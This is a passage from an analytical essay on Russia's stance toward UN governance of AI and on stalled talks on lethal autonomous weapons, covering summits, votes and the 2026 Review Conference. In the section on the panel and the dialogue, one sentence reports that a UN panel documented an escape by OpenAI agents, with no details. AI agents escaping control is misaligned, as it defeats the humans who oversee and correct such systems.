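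Nebenzia's later use of the summit is harder to defend. In December 2024 he cited the UN structure for AI that came out of the summit as a reason to keep AI out of the Security Council, although three months earlier his government had distanced itself from the document containing that structure.

### The panel and the dialogue

The General Assembly created both bodies in August 2025, and a month later Polyanskiy welcomed them. He looked forward to productive discussions based on respect for state sovereignty and on developers' compliance with national laws.

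The welcome is consistent with what he had said in 2023, because neither body can supervise anyone. The panel's forty members assess research, and the dialogue is a yearly meeting. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, a commentary from an American think tank, the dialogue's subjects include safe development, gaps in developing countries' capacity, and how to make national systems of AI governance work together. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* reports that the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

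The dialogue is open to more participants than Russia wants. CSIS describes it as a meeting of "governments and other stakeholders", which in UN usage includes companies, researchers and civil society. Russia wants only states to take part, and wants them to decide by consensus. RAPSI quotes Alexander Repkin, Russia's deputy envoy, as saying in September 2026 that these principles protect the interests of every member state and make decisions effective.

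Consensus rules certainly protect every member's interests, but it is more doubtful that they make decisions effective. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the AI panel's forty experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Russia in favour. Under the consensus rule that Russia recommends, the American objection would have been enough to leave the panel, which Russia had welcomed, without members.

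According to the Center on International Cooperation, the panel later published a detailed account of the OpenAI agents' escape, just as the Assembly's 2026 session opened. The panel could inform every government about an incident at a private American company, but it had no power to require the company to change anything.

### Who was invited to the AI summits

Russia contrasts the UN's "inclusive" bodies with what it describes as closed Western meetings. In September 2025 Polyanskiy cited the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits as examples. He said that most developing countries had not been invited to the Seoul summit and that the other two were similar, and he argued that the summits' documents could not be a foundation for common rules. He also asked who would decide which uses of AI are responsible, and predicted that the same small group of countries would.

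The complaint fits some of these meetings better than others:

| Summit | Who took part or signed |
|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU signed, among them China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration; 27 countries and the EU signed a ministers' statement |
| Paris, February 2025 | More than 100 countries took part, with India as co-chair; about 60 signed, including China but not the United States or Britain |

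The Bletchley summit was exclusive. Britain chose the guests and left out more than 160 UN members, including Russia. But the meeting was not purely Western. China signed the summit's declaration, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a Western bloc writing rules for its rivals. South Korea held a second summit in 2024, on military AI, and Polyanskiy may well have meant that one, since he was speaking about responsible military use at the time.

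The Paris summit does not fit this description. More than half of the world's governments were represented, and the two that refused to sign the final statement were the United States and Britain, which Russia usually accuses of imposing their rules on others. The next summit in the series took place in New Delhi in February 2026.

None of these meetings produced binding rules, so a country that stayed away lost influence but took on no obligations. That influence matters because voluntary standards can become normal practice before most governments have had a say. Polyanskiy's question about who decides is fair. But Russia also works through smaller groups when it suits its interests, and Nebenzia announced the BRICS network in the same speech where he criticised ad hoc coalitions.

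### Moscow, Washington and Beijing

By 2026 the United States was the most vocal opponent of international control over AI. In September 2025 Kratsios told the Council that Washington rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, according to the United Nations press summary. In February 2026, in New Delhi, he said the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September 2026 he told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A day earlier President Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and would encourage the technology, "not rein it in", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*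 (2026).

This leaves some room for cooperation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) quotes State Department official Jacob Helberg, who saw "potential benefits" in working with partners on some issues, and reports that talks with allies about certain security threats were continuing. The Center on International Cooperation also mentions a narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents. Such deals do not require a body above states, so Russia would have little basis for objecting to them on principle.

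China wants considerably more from the UN. Its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the Council in 2025 that the UN should play the central role in governing AI, through norms and standards based on broad consensus, and recalled China's proposal for a global AI cooperation organisation. A year later its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), and China called for public regulation and oversight of technology companies. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. It is unclear how intrusive an overseer Beijing would accept, and a requirement of broad consensus would give it many ways to block one.

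Russia talks about the UN in terms close to China's, but its central point, that no outside authority should supervise AI inside a country, is also the position of the United States. In 2025 Kratsios appealed to the "independence and sovereignty of nations", which is consistent with Polyanskiy's speech.

Russia and the United States differ on almost everything else. Russia wants governments to lead and companies to follow, while Kratsios warned that broad regulation stifles innovation. Polyanskiy described the AI race as a possible existential risk; at the same meeting, Kratsios dismissed "so-called existential risk" as an ideological fixation. Russia voted for the scientific panel's members and the United States voted against them. The United States also wants other countries to build their AI on American technology, which is close to what Russia fears.

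The American and Russian positions probably depend largely on who is ahead in AI. American companies lead, so the United States loses little if the UN does nothing. Russia has no comparable companies and gains from a forum where it can speak as an equal, as long as the forum cannot inspect what it does at home. In September 2026 Guterres called for work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Based on their stated positions, the United States would object to the framework, and Russia would object to any overseer that could act without its consent.

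## Whether existing arms-control forums are enough for military AI

Russia's third claim was that specialised forums already deal with military AI. The main one is the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), which met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons. Russia later also cited the UN Disarmament Commission, where all UN member states discuss disarmament for about three weeks a year. The Commission works by consensus and can only make recommendations, so Russia's argument depends mainly on the Group.

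The Group covers only part of military AI, so even if it worked perfectly, it would not be enough for the whole field. The GGE on LAWS's working draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. That description excludes AI that analyses intelligence, advises on nuclear weapons, or suggests targets for an officer to approve. The reports about Gaza that Slovenia raised in the Security Council in December 2024 concerned AI that identifies targets, which the Group might never have discussed.

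### How the Group worked

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has five protocols, the newest from 2003. Each covers a type of weapon or its remains and binds only the states that accept it. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons. The Group of Governmental Experts replaced these meetings in 2017.

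The last mandate of the Group of Governmental Experts, quoted in the agenda in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), was to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The final phrase allowed opponents and supporters of a treaty to work on the same text, because the elements could be used in either a binding protocol or a political declaration.

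Under the consensus rule, a paragraph stayed in the draft only if no state objected to it. The draft also stated that nothing had reached consensus until everything had, so a state could accept a sentence in one session and reopen it in the next. This encourages states to delete text, because removing a disputed sentence is often the quickest way to agree. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that Belgium warned against a "consensus spree" of deleted paragraphs at the March 2026 session.

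The consensus rule also applies to procedure. Many UN bodies settle agenda disputes by majority vote, but the convention's meetings do not, so one state can keep a meeting from starting. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office has argued that consensus there shifted from an aspiration to "a requirement without which action is impossible".

### Russia's case against a treaty

Russia has set out its objections in working papers for the Group since 2017 and in a 2024 submission to the Secretary-General. It argues first that international humanitarian law, which limits how armed forces may fight, already covers autonomous weapons and needs no additions. That law requires commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and take precautions, whatever weapon they use.

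The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes international humanitarian law, agrees that this law applies to autonomous weapons but has recommended new binding rules since 2021. The law expects people to judge whether a particular attack is lawful, and someone who activates an autonomous weapon may be unable to do so because they may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The history of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons also counts against Russia's position. In 1995 its parties banned blinding laser weapons, although general rules against unnecessary suffering already existed, and Russia later joined the protocol containing the ban.

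Russia said in 2017 that the main problem in defining autonomous weapons was the lack of working examples. In 2019 it proposed a definition covering unmanned equipment, other than munitions, that carries out combat or support tasks without any operator involvement. This is very narrow. It could exclude an exploding drone that chooses its own target after a soldier launches it, both because the drone is a munition and because a person was involved. The ICRC's definition is simpler and covers any weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention.

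The argument about missing examples was reasonable in 2017 but is much weaker now. Activists say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have been used in a few conflicts, though not widely, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026).

Russia's third objection is to the phrase "meaningful human control", which it says has no settled legal meaning and politicises the discussion. It accepts that people should control weapons but wants each state to decide how. Brazil told the Security Council in July 2023 that nothing could replace human judgement and accountability. Ecuador went further in Geneva, co-sponsoring a draft protocol that would legally require human control.

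Russia is right that the phrase is vague, but so is the rule against excessive civilian harm, which armed forces have applied for decades. States normally make such terms more precise by negotiating, and the Group had begun to do so. By September 2025 it was debating "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

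Finally, Russia argues that autonomous weapons could be more accurate than human operators and make fewer mistakes. This may be true of some of them. But the ICRC proposes banning only autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and restricting the rest. A system that shoots down incoming missiles could stay in service. The possible benefits are therefore a weak argument against this treaty, though they are a good argument against banning all autonomy in weapons.

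### The votes in New York

Treaty supporters also took the subject to the General Assembly, where Russia has no veto. Austria led the resolutions on autonomous weapons, while the Netherlands and South Korea drafted the one on AI in the military domain.

| Resolution | Subject | For / against / abstaining | States voting against | US vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241, December 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 152 / 4 / 11 | Russia, Belarus, India, Mali | For |
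| 79/62, December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 166 / 3 / 15 | Russia, Belarus, North Korea | For |
| 79/239, December 2024 | Military AI | 159 / 2 / 5 | Russia, North Korea | For |
| 80/57, December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164 / 6 / 7 | Six states, including Russia, Belarus, Israel, North Korea and the United States | Against |

Russia's main explanation was that the Assembly was opening a parallel track that would undermine the Group. This concern is reasonable in principle, and India raised a similar one in 2023. But the first resolution on autonomous weapons mostly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the second arranged informal consultations in New York, neither of which competed much with years of talks in Geneva. The third urged the Group itself to finish its work with a view to future negotiations. Duplication can hardly explain a vote against that resolution,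 so Russia was probably objecting to the negotiations themselves.

Russia's preference for Geneva also fits poorly with its call for inclusive forums. The convention has 128 parties, while the General Assembly has 193 members. Some developing countries are not parties to the convention, so they could discuss autonomous weapons as equals only in New York.

Until 2025, Russia was the only permanent member of the Security Council to vote against these texts. That year the United States, the world's strongest military power, joined Russia in voting against them, though a very large majority still voted in favor.

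The resolution on military AI addressed the gap in the Group's coverage. It affirmed that international law applies to AI in the military domain, including uses other than weapons, and requested a report on the wider risks and opportunities. In September 2025, according to the United Nations transcript, Guterres told the Security Council that his report recommended "a dedicated and inclusive process" for military AI. Russia had voted against the resolution because it saw it as duplicating existing work and as an attempt to bring ideas from selective summits into the UN.

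### Who decides what is responsible

The Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain in February 2023 without inviting Russia. South Korea held the second in September 2024, where about 60 countries endorsed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action". Spain held the third in February 2026. Guterres praised the initiative in the Council in 2025.

Polyanskiy's question about who decides which uses of AI are responsible has some merit here. "Responsible" is a moral word with no agreed legal definition. States that help define it can more easily call their own weapons responsible and a rival's reckless, and countries that are not invited cannot object to the wording.

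However, the summit texts give the word some content, such as compliance with international law, human accountability and proper testing. Russia could have said which of these it rejects. The usual remedy for an exclusive meeting is to move the discussion to a universal one. Resolution 79/239 did that, and Russia voted against it. Under Russia's own approach, the answer to Polyanskiy's question is that each government would decide for itself whether its weapons are under sufficient control, which should worry Russia's neighbours.

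China did not endorse the 2024 text either, and at the summit in Spain only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document. The United States and China did not sign. The summits have not produced a Western consensus that Russia would have to resist, and they are even less likely than the Group to lead to binding rules.

### The Group's final report

The Group's mandate ended in 2026, the year Guterres had set as the deadline for a treaty. The convention's Review Conference, held about every five years, was due that November.

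In September 2025 a group of 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Group's text. By August 2026 the number had grown to over 70, including 66 parties to the convention, according to a briefing by Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

The Group's last session overran by a day. On 5 September its members agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, as Agence France-Presse reported in Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text considerably weakened the argument that states did not know what they were discussing, though its definition was not a treaty definition. Russia joined the consensus, so it did not block everything.

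Russia did help to weaken the text, according to a Washington Post report relayed by the Ukrainian news site NV in *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). Citing documents and three people familiar with the talks, the Post reported that American and Russian officials had removed several safeguards, including provisions on ethics and oversight. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the report from the talks did not show how far they had progressed, but considered it a sufficient basis for starting negotiations.

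According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye also said for the record that the Group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument and that references to human control did not create new legal standards.

### The Review Conference

The dispute began the week before the conference, when two annual meetings on mines and explosive remnants of war, on 12 and 13 November, ended without adopting their agendas. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that Russia would let observer organisations speak only at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner", and that the whole segment would stop if any state complained of a breach. The conditions were aimed at the European Union, an observer since 1995, which had often used its time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland called them a prospective veto over what observers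 say.

Russia then blocked the agenda of the Review Conference itself when it opened on 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). A dispute about European speeches on Ukraine had stopped a discussion of autonomous weapons.

The conference reached the subject later that week. A clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. According to *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times (2026), about 100 states wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. On the final Friday, Russia repeatedly took the floor to object and propose small amendments.

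Magnus Løvold, who works for the pro-treaty Lex International Fund, followed the drafting through the night. As Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, tells it, supporters of a treaty gave way in stages:

- The plan for a protocol became a plan for an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions.
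- By 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

States adopted that version. Løvold also reports that the head of the Russian delegation said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The account is second-hand and comes from an opponent of Russia's position, but it would explain why concessions on content made so little difference.

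The new mandate gives states until 2028 to work out an instrument whose legal status is undecided. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. Guterres had aimed for a finished treaty by 2026, but the year's main conference did not agree to start negotiating one.

### Rules without the main military powers

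Russia says it is too early for a treaty because states do not yet agree, but it recommends a forum where it can block agreement. The November talks make this position hard to defend, because about 100 states were ready to negotiate and Russia's refusal was one of the main reasons they could not. Since Russia was partly responsible for the remaining disagreement, that disagreement is poor evidence that the subject needs more time. Russia was not alone, and American opposition might have been enough to prevent negotiations by itself, but Russia continued to oppose the word "negotiate" after the text no longer included a commitment to a treaty.

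Russia's best argument for relying on existing forums is that rules made without the main military powers would not bind them. A treaty among states that have no advanced autonomous weapons could change little on the battlefield and put its members at a disadvantage. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which supporters negotiated outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, gives this argument some support. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave, citing the threat from Russia.

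But the reply does not justify a veto. Russia could negotiate, vote against the treaty and refuse to ratify it, and it would then have no obligations under it. The consensus rule also lets Russia stop other states from making rules for themselves under the convention. Those rules could still be useful. The mine ban led its members to destroy tens of millions of stockpiled mines, even though the largest powers did not join.

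Some treaty supporters now want to repeat that approach. Before the conference, Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a parallel process outside the convention. Such a process would probably produce stricter rules sooner, but Russia would almost certainly not take part.
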